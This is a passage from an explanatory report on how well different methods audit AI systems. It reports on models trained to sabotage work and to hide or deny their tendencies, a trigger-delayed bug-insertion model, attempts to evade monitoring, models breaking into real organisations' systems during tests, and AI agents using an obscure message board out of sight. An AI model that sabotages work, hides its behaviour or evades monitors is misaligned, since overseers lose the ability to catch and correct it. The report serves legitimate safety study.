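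These losses are consistent with the rule that adding a method cannot reduce the total found if the existing methods get as much time as before. In AuditBench, the agent had 25,000 tokens of its own regardless of its tools, so attending to Petri's summaries left fewer tokens for chat. The same can happen if the supermarket gives its red team a log-analysis program but no more time.

The study is therefore closer to a test of the equal-effort claim, although the budget doesn't count the computing done by the tools. The agent never had more than one added tool at a time, so the study cannot show whether more tools would add more distractions or whether a second tool would have corrected the false leads from the first.

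Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. Human auditors may also use tools differently from agents. Greenblatt, who also commented on Marks's essay, suggested that a tool might greatly help an AI agent by sparing it work that a person could simply do. Such a tool would add little to a human audit.

### Three saboteurs and two ordinary models

Including innocent models in an auditing game tests whether auditors can avoid false accusations as well as find failures. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. Two more versions had no such training. An automated agent then produced about 2,100 transcripts with the settings Anthropic uses before a real release, and a human auditor had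 two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

The human auditor classified all five models correctly. The automated agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, the one whose training had encouraged the most blatant damage. The agent had recorded clear sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts and had almost always scored those transcripts correctly. But its summary and averages obscured this evidence because all the models, including the two that were not saboteurs, misbehaved in various ways. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

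This comparison does vary the method, since human review of the same transcripts raised the number of saboteurs caught from one to three. But the sabotage was overt, and there was only one human auditor, who did similar work in Anthropic's real audits. The test also made automation look weaker than it might be in practice. Treutlein and colleagues note that the automated scores would have told all three saboteurs apart from the regular version of Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved much less than the two innocent models in the game.

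### The model that passed the audit

Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview describes a later exercise in which the audit missed a planted failure. The company trained a model to introduce bugs into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file, a document in which a model keeps notes for later use. Anthropic chose this behaviour because it would be hard for an audit to detect, but did not train the model to hide it or avoid mentioning it.

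The likely reason is similar to why the red team struggled with the forgotten nut allergy. More conversations of the usual kind won't help if auditors don't recreate the sequence of sessions that triggers the behaviour. Anthropic considers the result consistent with its view that an audit can miss behaviour that rarely or never occurs under the conditions it examines.

Anthropic's monitoring system, which reviews records of its models at work, detected the bugs. This directly shows that a second method can find a failure that the first missed. The system also flagged all three saboteurs from the earlier game, but there it added nothing to the human auditor's findings.

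Monitoring can flag the bugs only once the model has started to write them. Anthropic reports that its staff's use of its models did not trigger the behaviour, so monitoring would have had nothing to detect until that use changed. Monitoring can also miss attacks that do occur. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks looking for ways around the monitoring system, and it caught almost none of the attacks that used the best strategy.

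The same report counts its earlier exercises as successes for auditing. They include the search that found 7 of 10 planted tendencies, so "success" there means the method worked most of the time. They also include audits of four models that had learned to misbehave under a realistic version of Anthropic's training. The automated audit rated all four worse than the corresponding ordinary models, and a brief human review found seriously deceptive behaviour in each. But the review also found some concerning behaviour in the ordinary models, which makes this a less clear-cut test than the game with saboteurs.

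### Whether planted failures resemble natural ones

The main objection to all these tests is that a planted failure may be easier or harder to find than an accidental one. Some planted failures are probably easier to find, because Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that the narrow training used to plant them changes a small and readable part of a model's internal computations, whereas a natural tendency may be more spread out. In their results, the planting method also affected how often the agent succeeded. Averaged across tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, even though both groups had the same 14 tendencies.

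Greenblatt worried mainly about models more capable than those of 2025. He argued that models at that time were bad at keeping secrets, so simply provoking them in conversation worked very well. He did not expect this to work on more capable models, and he feared that researchers would improve their scores on test models without getting better at the cases that matter.

Planted failures can also be harder to find than natural ones, because researchers trained many of these models to deny their tendencies. OpenAI's GPT-4o update did not appear to hide its sycophancy, and users noticed it within days. Most faults in a meal planner are not hidden either. For example, an auditor who checks the packaging will find an outdated ingredient list in the recipe database. These games plant faults in a model or its instructions, so they provide no evidence about how well different methods find faults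 in databases or interfaces.

One reply is to plant failures in many different ways and trust only the results that hold across all of them. By that standard, AuditBench gives little support to any single tool, since even the best tools hardly helped against the hardest models. Marks and Roger agree that building good test models is the hard and important part of this research.

Planted failures can also be useful for comparing methods, even if the success rates are wrong. If natural failures were uniformly harder to find, every method would do worse, but the better one might still lead. However, the ranking of the tools in AuditBench changed with how the researchers had trained the models, which is another reason for caution. A planted failure is more informative when an audit misses it. For example, the model with the memory file wasn't trying to deceive anyone, so an audit that missed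 its behaviour would probably also miss the same behaviour in a model that concealed it.

Researchers can also check whether methods that find planted failures find natural ones. Anthropic's red-teaming agent found behaviours in Claude 4 that nobody had planted. However, when Anthropic later examined the incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests, it concluded that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe. Neither case shows what fraction of natural failures audits miss.

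A real incident that people have already investigated can partly substitute for planted failures. *How good are slop-vestigators?* describes a benchmark built from a published investigation of a message board that OpenAI agents had used on an obscure German wiki. The benchmark uses 38 core findings from the human investigators' report, which AI investigators have to reproduce from the original logs. Nobody designed these failures to suit a test, but the list contains only what the human investigators found, so an AI investigator would get no credit for noticing a failure they missed.

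## More methods, or only more evaluators and more effort

An auditor who adds a method usually adds people, hours and attempts as well, and any of these alone might account for the extra failures found. In a 1998 usability study, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John gave four evaluators the same videotapes of user tests and asked each to list the problems. The lists contained 93 different problems, of which only 20% appeared on every list and 46% appeared on just one. All four had watched the same tapes, so the differences came from the evaluators.

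Evaluators who apply the same method to the same system often report different problems, which Hertzum and Jacobsen named the evaluator effect. *The Evaluator Effect* (2001) reviewed 11 studies of this kind. For each pair of evaluators, they divided the number of problems that both reported by the number that at least one reported. The average ranged from 5% to 65% across the studies, and the effect appeared in user tests, walkthroughs and specialists' reviews.

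If two evaluators' lists are equally long, the second adds 90% to the first's total when they agree on 5% of all the problems found, and 21% when they agree on 65%. If an auditor adds a field test and finds 21% more failures, a second red teamer might therefore have added just as many.

However, more people still don't find everything. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that pooling two human reports raised the mean identification of planted flaws from 21.9% to 33.9%. Even when they pooled every human report, 19 of the 33 flaws had not been fully identified.

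### Three ways to spend the same money

To learn what a method itself contributes, an auditor has to compare three uses of the same money: more of the existing method with the same people, the existing method with new people, and a new method. Suppose the supermarket's red team has already found 20 failures in the meal planner. The supermarket then tries all three from that starting point, with these invented results:

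| Use of the next £5,000 | New failures |
|---|---|
| The same red teamers carry on | 4 |
| New red teamers start, with the same instructions | 7 |
| New people do a field test | 9 |

Field testing found 9 failures, but more hours would have produced 4 anyway and new people another 3. Without the first two rows, the supermarket would credit all 9 to field testing, when its advantage is only 2. Field testing could still be worth more than this if it found failures that no red teamer would find, which is a reason to compare the failures on the three lists as well as count them.

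The new red teamers have to come from the same pool as the old ones, or they would count as a different kind of observer. Each row also needs several groups, because one exceptional tester could easily produce a difference of 2 or 3.

This is expensive with people but fairly cheap with AI models, because an auditor can run the same model again or give its instructions to a different one. Most of the recent evidence comes from models that look for vulnerabilities in ordinary software.

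### Three models, one run each

Echo, a company that sells software security, published a comparison of three AI models on 18 November 2026. Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 each examined the same three open-source packages using Echo's search program. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* that they found 121 distinct potential issues. Of these, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two and 1 by all three.

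Echo's results are weaker evidence for using several models than they appear, because each model ran only once, according to Infosecurity Magazine. If Mythos had examined the code three times, its three lists would also have differed, so the results don't show which differences came from the models and which from variation between runs.

*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a benchmark from another security vendor, gives an idea of how much repeated runs can differ. Several models each scanned the same code five times. They reported 161 distinct findings that were not on Snyk's reference list. Of these, 80 appeared in only one of the five runs and 22 appeared in all five. We can use the full distribution to calculate what to expect from three randomly chosen runs and compare that with Echo's result.

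| Issues reported in | Three runs of the same model (from Snyk's figures) | One run each of three models (Echo) |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 55% | 83% |
| Two runs | 22% | 17% |
| All three runs | 23% | 1% |

More than half of the issues would have been unique to one run even if Echo had used the same model three times. Chance can therefore explain a good part of Echo's headline figure, but it doesn't easily explain why only one issue was reported by all three models. The comparison probably also makes repeated runs look less consistent than they are, because it leaves out the findings on Snyk's reference list, 85% of which appeared in all five runs. So the models probably do find different issues, but the two studies used different code and different rules for matching reports, so the size of the difference is unknown.

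According to Infosecurity Magazine, Mythos had 25 findings that passed automated validation, compared with 9 for GLM-5.3 and 8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Echo paid about $303 for the Mythos runs, $30 for Sol and $22 for GLM-5.3. For the price of Mythos, Echo could have repeated Sol's search ten times or GLM-5.3's almost fourteen times. Echo cautions that the prices reflect its own access terms, but a comparison at equal cost might have ranked the models quite differently.

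### Repeating one model or adding another

*HoF-Bench* (2026) comes closest to testing the equal-effort claim. It measures how many of 95 known vulnerabilities in real software a model can rediscover. Four runs of the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, found 65, while one run of each of the four leading models would find 68 on average.

Four runs with a different model each time found only 3 more vulnerabilities than four runs of the same model. Going from one run to four runs of the same model added between 12 and 20, depending on the model. Most of the benefit therefore came from the extra runs, and comparatively little from changing the model. Cost made a larger difference. Twelve runs divided among three inexpensive models found 70 vulnerabilities for $66, whereas the four runs of Luna cost $128. That result doesn't isolate the value of variety either, since twelve runs of a single cheap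 model might have done as well.

In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), ten runs of a small model, GPT-5 mini, covered 97–99% of what each of three stronger models reported. One run covered 72–78%. Two runs of GPT-5 mini overlapped by 79%, so its findings differed from the stronger models' findings hardly more than they differed from one run to the next. The paper concludes that several runs of the small model were a better use of the budget than one run of a leading model. But this was a narrow checking task on one program, and the repeated runs stopped before anyone had tested whether the findings were real.

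Other studies support combining models, but they don't hold effort constant. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), the models together found 265 confirmed causes of security flaws, while the best model found 160. Each model had two runs, so the combined list came from many more runs than the best model's did. In the same study, two runs of one model shared between 35% and 83% of their confirmed causes, a range almost as wide as the one Hertzum and Jacobsen reported for people.

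*PROBE* (2026), which compared AI agents' findings with the bugs that programmers later fixed, offers an explanation for these patterns. On average, 63% of one run's findings recurred in another run of the same model. For a second model, the figure was 57%. The paper describes the findings as a stable core that most runs report, plus an endless supply of rare ones. If that is right, almost any additional run will report something new, so new findings from an added method are very weak evidence for the method. Anthropic had already shown that repetition alone can produce a large gain, when pooling parallel runs raised its investigator agent's success rate.

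### An assistant or another colleague

Human auditors can get help from an AI assistant instead of from more people. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), participants used such a tool to audit two commercial language models and identified failures on 26 topics. That number doesn't show how much the tool helped, because the same people might have found many of the failures without it.

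In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 students, most of whom had never done red teaming, to make a shopping chatbot fail. Each student worked for 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with AI agents that suggested attacks, pointed out possible failures and drafted reports. About half did the unassisted session first. Because the same people worked for the same time in both conditions, extra people or hours cannot explain the results.

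With assistance, the average student's success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. The average student also tried more attack strategies (3.3 instead of 2.5), such as claiming to be a professional or slipping a false premise into a question. But assistance didn't broaden the search of the group as a whole, because the 71 students together tried every strategy and reached every type of failure with or without it.

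This might matter to a supermarket with two testers but would barely matter to one with 71. The median number of students who tried a strategy was 10 out of 71 without assistance and 21.5 with it. A student picked at random would therefore have about a 14% chance of trying such a strategy alone and a 30% chance with assistance. If two students worked separately without assistance, the chance that at least one tried it would be 26%, and with three it would be 37%. In this respect the assistant was worth one or two extra colleagues, who would each have spent another 12 minutes.

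Assistance also raised the group's number of successful attacks, from 11 out of 248 to 51 out of 310. These figures count attacks rather than distinct failures, so many of the 51 could have exposed the same weakness.

The assistant may also have made the students' work more alike. Thirty-three of them used only the attacks it suggested, and several said its examples had shaped the attacks they wrote later. When it flagged a failure, the students chose the same category it did 96% of the time. They submitted 150 of its 160 draft reports unchanged. Adding people helps largely because they notice different things, so an assistant that leads everyone to notice the same things would reduce that benefit. The assistant and the chatbot also both ran on Gemini 2.5 models, which might well share blind spots.

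### Nine judges and two votes

AI models also increasingly judge the outputs in an audit, and an auditor might hope that judges from different companies would correct one another's mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people.

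The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the formula for the effective number of independent methods, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best judge alone. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

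Kohli tested whether the judges erred on the same pairs only because those pairs were hard for everyone, measuring difficulty by how much the 100 people disagreed. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall from what independent judges would have achieved. The rest suggests that the models share mistakes that people do not make, although disagreement among people may not reflect what is difficult for a model.

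*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) obtained a somewhat higher number, 3.51 independent judges out of ten. It also compared two judges that differed only in their random training seed. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Different models are therefore more independent of each other than near-copies are, but still far from fully independent.

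These numbers are for majority votes, but an audit doesn't have to follow the majority. At least one of Kohli's nine judges gave the right answer on 949 of the 1,000 pairs. If the supermarket investigated every recipe that any judge called dangerous, the extra judges could catch many failures that the best judge missed. Some of the 949 are luck, because judges who disagree among three possible answers will often include the right one. Somebody also has to work out which judge to believe. Kohli's judges were labelling sentences, and judges looking for unsafe recipes might have more or less in common with each other.

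### Whether programs can replace human red teamers

Automated red teaming can make thousands of attempts for the price of a few hours of a person's time. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) describes recent studies in which automated attackers found more vulnerabilities on standard benchmarks than people did, faster and at lower cost. Some readers conclude that human red teamers are becoming unnecessary. If the number of attempts determines how many failures an audit finds, as much of the evidence from software suggests, a supermarket with a fixed budget should buy the cheapest attempts.

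Gaikwad accepts the results but objects to the conclusion. A benchmark's makers choose its list of harms in advance, so the studies measure how quickly an attacker searches that list, not whether it covers the harms that occur in use. A program with a list of common allergens could test the meal planner on all of them overnight, but it might never try a message in Bengali, or one from a customer who calls peanuts groundnuts. Gaikwad therefore proposes scoring evaluators separately on how efficiently they search known harms and how quickly they discover unlisted ones.

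People may have another advantage because, as Ghanem and Al-Bander point out, a human reviewer shares no model, tools or safeguards with the AI system under audit. If the reviewer and the system tend to miss the same failures, it must be because those failures are hard to spot. An automated red teamer built on the same model as the meal planner would share much more with it.

Developers can add new harms to the list as users encounter them. Gaikwad agrees that this helps and suggests it may be why attacks in other languages succeed less often than in 2023. But incident databases draw mostly on English-language news, so harms missing from the original list are likely to be missing from the updates too.

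To see whether the gap persists, Gaikwad sent 75 harmful requests from an existing benchmark to a Llama 3.1 model in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. None of the English requests produced an unsafe reply, but 35 of the 375 translated requests (9.3%) did. An AI model labelled the replies. It labelled six replies to one group of Yoruba requests unsafe, a rate of 24%, but no Yoruba speaker checked them. The difference between English and the other five languages combined is still unlikely to be due to chance.

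The experiment supports Gaikwad's claim that the choice of tests can hide failures, but it doesn't clearly support the use of human red teamers, because one program translated the requests and another judged the replies. Once someone had thought of adding five languages, automation found the failures in about two hours on a laptop. On this evidence, people are needed to decide what the programs should look for, but it is unclear whether they are also needed to carry out the attacks.

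Gaikwad says it would count against the argument if an automated attacker restricted to an English-centred list found harms specific to other cultures as often as evaluators from those cultures did. A fair test would also have to control the instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compares the instructions given to people and programs in red-teaming exercises. If the supermarket asks its staff to look for anything that could hurt a customer but gives its program a list of allergens, the staff may cover more kinds of harm simply because their assignment was broader. Both would need the same open instructions and the same budget, and the judges should include people who could recognise a harm that was not on any list.

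## Comparing published audits that used many methods with those that used few

Comparing published audits would take fewer resources than running new experiments, but a limited search found no study that relates the number of methods used in each audit to the failures found, and so no measurement of the effect.

Researchers have assembled several collections of audits for other purposes. None can be used to test whether audits that use more methods find more failures, but they show the problems such a test would have to address.

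### What the collections record

*Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 audits of public-facing algorithms, such as search engines and advertising systems. For each audit, Bandy noted the kind of problem and how the researchers obtained their data, for example by hiring real users or writing programs that impersonated users. Of the 21 audits that looked for discrimination, 20 list a single method. The exception, a 2014 study of prices at Walmart, Expedia and Orbitz, used both real users and programs that impersonated them.

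*WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024), a later review, covered 176 audits of online platforms. Most of the auditors collected a platform's output automatically, either without imitating any particular user (87 audits) or while imitating users with certain characteristics (48). Auditors recruited real users in another 32 audits and used other methods in 14. These numbers add up to 181, so if every audit used at least one method, at most five used more than one.

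Five audits are too few for a useful comparison, because one more success would raise their success rate by 20 percentage points. Urman and colleagues recorded which problem each audit looked for, but not whether the auditors found it. Some methods were also associated with particular systems. All ten audits that repurposed a platform's own functions examined advert delivery, so if they had found more failures than the rest, either the method or the type of system could have been the reason.

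In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) screened 4,259 documents for AI audits that examine how the parts of a system work together, and kept 58. Of these documents, 65.5% propose or conceptualise an approach rather than apply an existing one, so they are not all completed audits. They also counted the qualities, such as transparency or robustness, that each document set out to assess. The average was seven, and one document listed 18. The number of qualities is a poor guide to the number of methods, because an auditor could check a meal planner's accuracy, consistency and fairness with a single benchmark, or use three methods to check its accuracy alone.

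*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) is a somewhat older collection, but it covers the widest range of auditors. It compares 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 with examples from journalism, civil society, government, law firms and consultancies. The academic studies relied mainly on quantitative tests. Journalists combined statistics with interviews, documents and data that readers had donated. Civil society organisations used the most diverse methods, including forensic examination of devices, requests for public records and interviews with refugees.

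Birhane and colleagues judged that journalists' audits had the greatest impact and that civil society's often had a significant one, while the impact of academic audits was often unclear. This doesn't show that using a variety of methods finds more failures, because they recorded impact, such as a lawsuit or a change to a product, and not the number of failures found. One well-publicised failure can have more impact than many that get little attention. They also thought that an audit's effectiveness was more likely to depend on its target, its goals and the types of harm it investigated than on the details of how auditors carried it out.

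### Audits that all use the same method

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. The law largely fixes the method. The auditor calculates the share of applicants in each sex and racial group that the tool selects, or that it scores above the median, and divides this by the highest share for any group to get the impact ratio. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination, although this rule is not the legal standard.

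Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for these audits for *Auditing the Audits*. They found 116 audits in 44 reports published between July 2023 and November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

Because the method hardly varies, these audits cannot show whether more methods find more failures. They do show how much results can differ when the method stays the same. About half the audits contained a warning sign. Some of the difference may come from the tools, but the way auditors broke down the results also mattered. All the ratios below 0.8 came from comparisons by race or by combinations of race and sex, so an auditor who had looked only at sex would have found none in any of the 116 audits.

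The data varied as well. Most reports used records of real applicants, but 16% used test data, and some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function. In 83% of the audits, the auditors did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a tool is known to have selected a out of n applicants from a group, and x more applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from

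a/(n + x) to (a + x)/(n + x).

Suppose that in the example above, another 25 applicants did not state their sex. If all 25 were women, the tool may have selected between 40 and 65 of 125 women, or 32% to 52%. With the men's rate still at 50%, the impact ratio could be as low as 0.64 or as high as 1.04. On this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might really have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants belonged to the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure was 28%. An audit that reports no low ratio may therefore have missed one, and comparing audits requires knowing how much data each lacked.

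### How a gap can appear when methods make no difference

Suppose researchers collect 200 audits, half of them large and half small. Large audits find a failure 80% of the time and small ones 40%, regardless of how many methods they use. But 80 of the large audits and 20 of the small ones use many methods, because a larger budget pays for more of everything, including methods.

| | Many methods | Few methods |
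|---|---|---|
| Large audits that found a failure | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Small audits that found a failure | 8 of 20 (40%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| All audits that found a failure | 72 of 100 (72%) | 48 of 100 (48%) |

The audits with many methods succeed 72% of the time and those with few 48%, although the number of methods has no effect. The gap disappears when the researchers compare large audits only with large audits, and small with small. This confounding by audit size exaggerates the evidence that audits using more methods find more failures. Recording each audit's budget and comparing audits of similar size corrects for it.

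The remedy works only if the researchers can measure size accurately. Suppose they have to guess it from the published report and put one audit in five in the wrong group. Among the audits they label large, 68 used many methods and 32 used few, but only 64 of the 68 and 16 of the 32 really were large. The success rates in this group are 78% for audits that used many methods and 60% for those that used few. Among the audits they label small, the rates are 60% and 42%. Comparing within each group reduces the gap only from 24 points to about 18, and a reader might well mistake the remaining gap for the effect of using more methods.

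Researchers comparing published audits would often have to guess what resources the auditors had, including their level of access, computing power and time. Only seven of the 20 evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues examined specified these resources. One expert they interviewed also said that time and other resources are often hard to measure when an evaluation is chaotic.

Comparing audits with equal budgets provides evidence about the equal-effort claim. To test the added-method claim, researchers would have to compare audits that spent the same number of hours on the methods they shared but could differ in total hours.

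### Access and skill

An auditor cannot review logs or interview staff without the company's cooperation. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 audit practitioners for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024) and note that internal auditors get better access than external ones. Davis and colleagues found that access strongly influences how auditors design an audit. In one of their examples, auditors of the hiring company Pymetrics examined a single product because they could not access the others. Good access lets auditors use more methods and probably also helps each method find more failures, so it exaggerates the benefit of using many methods when published audits are compared.

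Access can also lead auditors to find fewer failures if the company attaches conditions to it. Birhane and colleagues describe how HireVue, which sells hiring software, commissioned an audit of its own product and defined what the auditors would evaluate. An auditor with access to a company's files, logs and offices could use many methods and still find few failures if the company excluded the feature that customers complain about. Researchers should therefore record who set the scope and what the auditors could see, and compare audits that are alike in both respects.

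Skilled auditors may use more methods and also find more failures with each one, which would again bias the comparison in favour of audits with many methods. The best remedy is to compare audits by the same auditor, which requires auditors who publish several audits and vary their methods. Three firms produced more than half of the 44 New York reports, which suggests that some fields may have enough repeat auditors.

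Gerchick and colleagues found that several employers appeared to have posted results from the same analysis of the same tool. All the apparent duplicates came from one auditing firm. If researchers counted each as a separate audit, they could mistake one finding for several and give that firm's methods too much weight.

An auditor's skill is also hard to judge from a report. Of the 20 reports Staufer and colleagues examined, 12 gave details of the auditors' expertise, but only three described the auditors' background, such as their record of previous evaluations.

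### Why the audit took place

Audits prompted by reports of harm are more likely to find failures than routine audits. Birhane and colleagues note that audits by ProPublica and The Markup, two news organisations known for investigating algorithms, start from tips sent in by the public. Journalists also tend to combine several methods, so a collection that mixed their audits with routine academic tests could show a strong association between using more methods and finding more failures, even though much of that association would come from the tips.

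Precise tips can produce the opposite bias. An auditor who hears that the meal planner ignores sesame allergies can confirm it with ten messages and doesn't need a second method. If many audits start this way, single-method audits will have a high success rate.

Researchers could deal with both biases by recording what prompted each audit and analysing audits of suspected systems separately. They could also restrict the comparison to audits that a law or a fixed schedule required. They would still have to check who complied, because Local Law 144 leaves employers considerable discretion over whether it covers their tools, and Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

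### Audits that nobody sees

Auditors and companies decide which results to publish. Companies rarely release their internal teams' product audits, according to Birhane and colleagues, and at least one law firm that audits AI systems advertises much of its work as "privileged and confidential". Among the New York audits, one auditor declared whether each tool had passed, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that firm in which a tool had failed. The tools may all have deserved to pass, or employers may have chosen not to publish the failures.

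A preference for publishing failures can bias the comparison for or against audits with many methods, depending on which clean results go unpublished. Suppose 100 audits use many methods, 100 use few, and half of each group find a failure. Auditors publish every audit that finds one. They also publish 40 of the 50 clean results from the audits with many methods, which were too expensive to leave unpublished, but only 10 of the 50 clean results from the others. Among the published audits, 50 of the 90 with many methods (56%) found a failure, compared with 50 of the 60 with few (83%). Using more methods therefore appears to make an audit less likely to find a failure, even though the rate was the same in both groups.

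The bias would run the other way if newspapers abandoned long investigations that found no failures while academics published simple tests that found none. Academics do publish some such results. For example, Bandy's review includes a study of search results that observed "virtually no difference" in the political leaning of the sources between searches for Democrats and searches for Republicans.

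The remedy is a register that lists audits when they begin, so that researchers can find out what happened to those that were never published. Preserving old reports would help too. Gerchick and colleagues noticed employers and auditors erasing old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. They recommend that the enforcing agency keep a public collection of all audits and that employers leave old ones online.

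### Longer reports appear to use more methods

A researcher who counts methods in published reports is partly measuring how thoroughly the auditors described their work. A long report may describe several kinds of red teaming separately, while a short one has a single line about adversarial testing. The long report probably also lists more failures, including minor ones that a summary would leave out. Reports that list more methods would then tend to list more failures, even if the auditors all did the same work.

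Staufer and colleagues rated how fully each report described nine aspects of the evaluation, from 0 for no information to 2 for comprehensive information. Scores can differ substantially even between documents from the same developer. Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models averaged 1.11, while the separate model card for the same models averaged 0.78. Google DeepMind's four documents had averages from 0.56 to 1.44.

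To reduce this bias, researchers could ask the auditors for their test plans and raw lists of findings, and use the same rule to distinguish methods in every audit. The people who count the methods should not know what the audit found. They would also need practice, since Bandy and a second coder agreed only moderately when they first classified the problems that audits had addressed, and agreed perfectly after revising the scheme.

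### When a finding comes before the method

Auditors often choose their next method after seeing the results of the last one. Suppose 100 companies each start with red teaming, and 40 find a failure. Thirty of those 40 then commission a field test to learn how many customers the failure affects. Of the 60 that found nothing, 15 also commission a field test. None of the field tests finds anything new.

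Of the 45 companies that used two methods, 30 (67%) have found a failure, compared with 10 (18%) of the 55 that used only red teaming. This gap is twice as large as the one that budget differences produced in the earlier example, but the second method contributed nothing to it, because companies added that method after finding failures.

Adjusting statistically for budget or skill does not remove this problem, because it would arise even if all 100 companies were identical. Researchers need to know when the auditors chose each method and made each finding. They can then count only the methods in a plan written before testing began. In this example every company planned one method, so there would be no difference to explain.

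Conversely, auditors may keep adding methods until they find a failure or run out of money. If the system has few failures, this produces audits with many methods and no findings, which makes additional methods look useless. Dated records would solve this problem as well.

### The data that a sound study would need

The study should start from a list of audits that includes those that found no failures, were never published, or were abandoned. For each audit, researchers would need to know what prompted it, which version of the system was examined, who the auditors were, who chose and paid them, and what they had access to. Researchers would also need the original plan and, for each method, its inputs, who observed the results, what counted as a failure, when it began, and how much money and how many hours it took.

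Researchers would need every finding from each audit, with its date and the method that produced it. Most large audits may find at least one failure, so recording only whether an audit found any might not show whether additional methods helped. Judges who did not know how many methods each audit used would have to verify the findings, merge duplicates and rate their severity.

Little of this information is public, and few rules require auditors to disclose it. Of the 21 governance frameworks that Staufer and colleagues analysed, including laws, voluntary standards and company policies, only two called for reports to disclose the auditors' access and resources. Eight called for information about how the auditors were selected and paid. Standard procedures would also make audits easier to compare, but they are rare. Ojewale and colleagues cite a survey of 152 practitioners in which only 7%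 used a standardised framework for the whole audit.

The study would have to be large. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of audits that find a failure with few methods and with many. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

audits in each group. If the shares are 60% and 70%, n is about 350, or 700 audits in total. If they are 60% and 80%, about 80 in each group would be enough. Both numbers assume that the two groups are otherwise alike, and comparing only audits with similar budgets, access and auditors would require more.

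A regulator could avoid many of these difficulties by assigning methods at random. A city that already required employers to audit their hiring tools could require a randomly chosen half to add a second method, such as a trial with volunteer applicants, and to report both sets of results. Neither suspicion nor an early finding would then determine which audits used more methods. To test the equal-effort claim as well, the city would have to require the other half to spend the same amount on more of the original method.

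## False findings, and what a clean result from several methods shows

Any method that can find a failure can also report one that doesn't exist. If five methods each have a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about an AI meal planner with no failures, and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. With ten methods it is 40%. Auditors who count every report as a failure will therefore appear to find more failures as they add methods, even if the system has none.

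A single method can have the same problem if auditors use it to check many suspicions. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) compares statistical tests that look for combinations of personal attributes that a language model treats unusually. Two of the tests raised a false alarm in every dataset where the researchers had planted nothing. About 1% of the two tests' reports were true.

Searches by AI agents can be almost as unreliable. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI models look for patterns in other models' behaviour, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English for the same dish. The estimated false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported patterns that are false, ranged from about 40% to nearly 100% depending on the search method. A single striking example is easy to mistake for a pattern. AuditBench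 would not have exposed this problem because it did not penalise wrong guesses.

### Confirming a finding

Auditors can remove many false findings by checking each report with a second method. Suppose the supermarket's red team submits 50 reports, of which 30 are true. The second method confirms 80% of the true reports and 10% of the false ones, leaving 24 true and 2 false. Precision rises from 60% to 92%, but the auditors discard 6 real failures.

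Requiring confirmation discards more true findings if the second method cannot detect some of the failures. Suppose 10 of the 30 true reports are about allergies that the planner forgets in long conversations, and the second method sends only single messages. It confirms none of these 10 and 16 of the other 20. The audit now has 16 true findings and 2 false ones, so its precision is still 89%, but it has discarded 14 of the 30 real failures. An auditor who looked only at precision would hardly notice. A lack of confirmation is evidence against a report only if the second method would probably have exposed the failure. For the forgotten allergies, the auditor should repeat the long conversation and have someone else judge the replies.

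Madras and colleagues measured a similar trade-off when they confirmed patterns with new queries instead of a different method. They used half of each search's queries to find candidate patterns and half to retest them. This brought the false discovery rate close to their 10% target, but the searches made 36% fewer true discoveries on average with the same total number of queries. Their own method, which adjusts its standard of evidence to the number of patterns it has tested, recovered some of this loss. Both results are estimates because nobody had a complete list of the models' real patterns.

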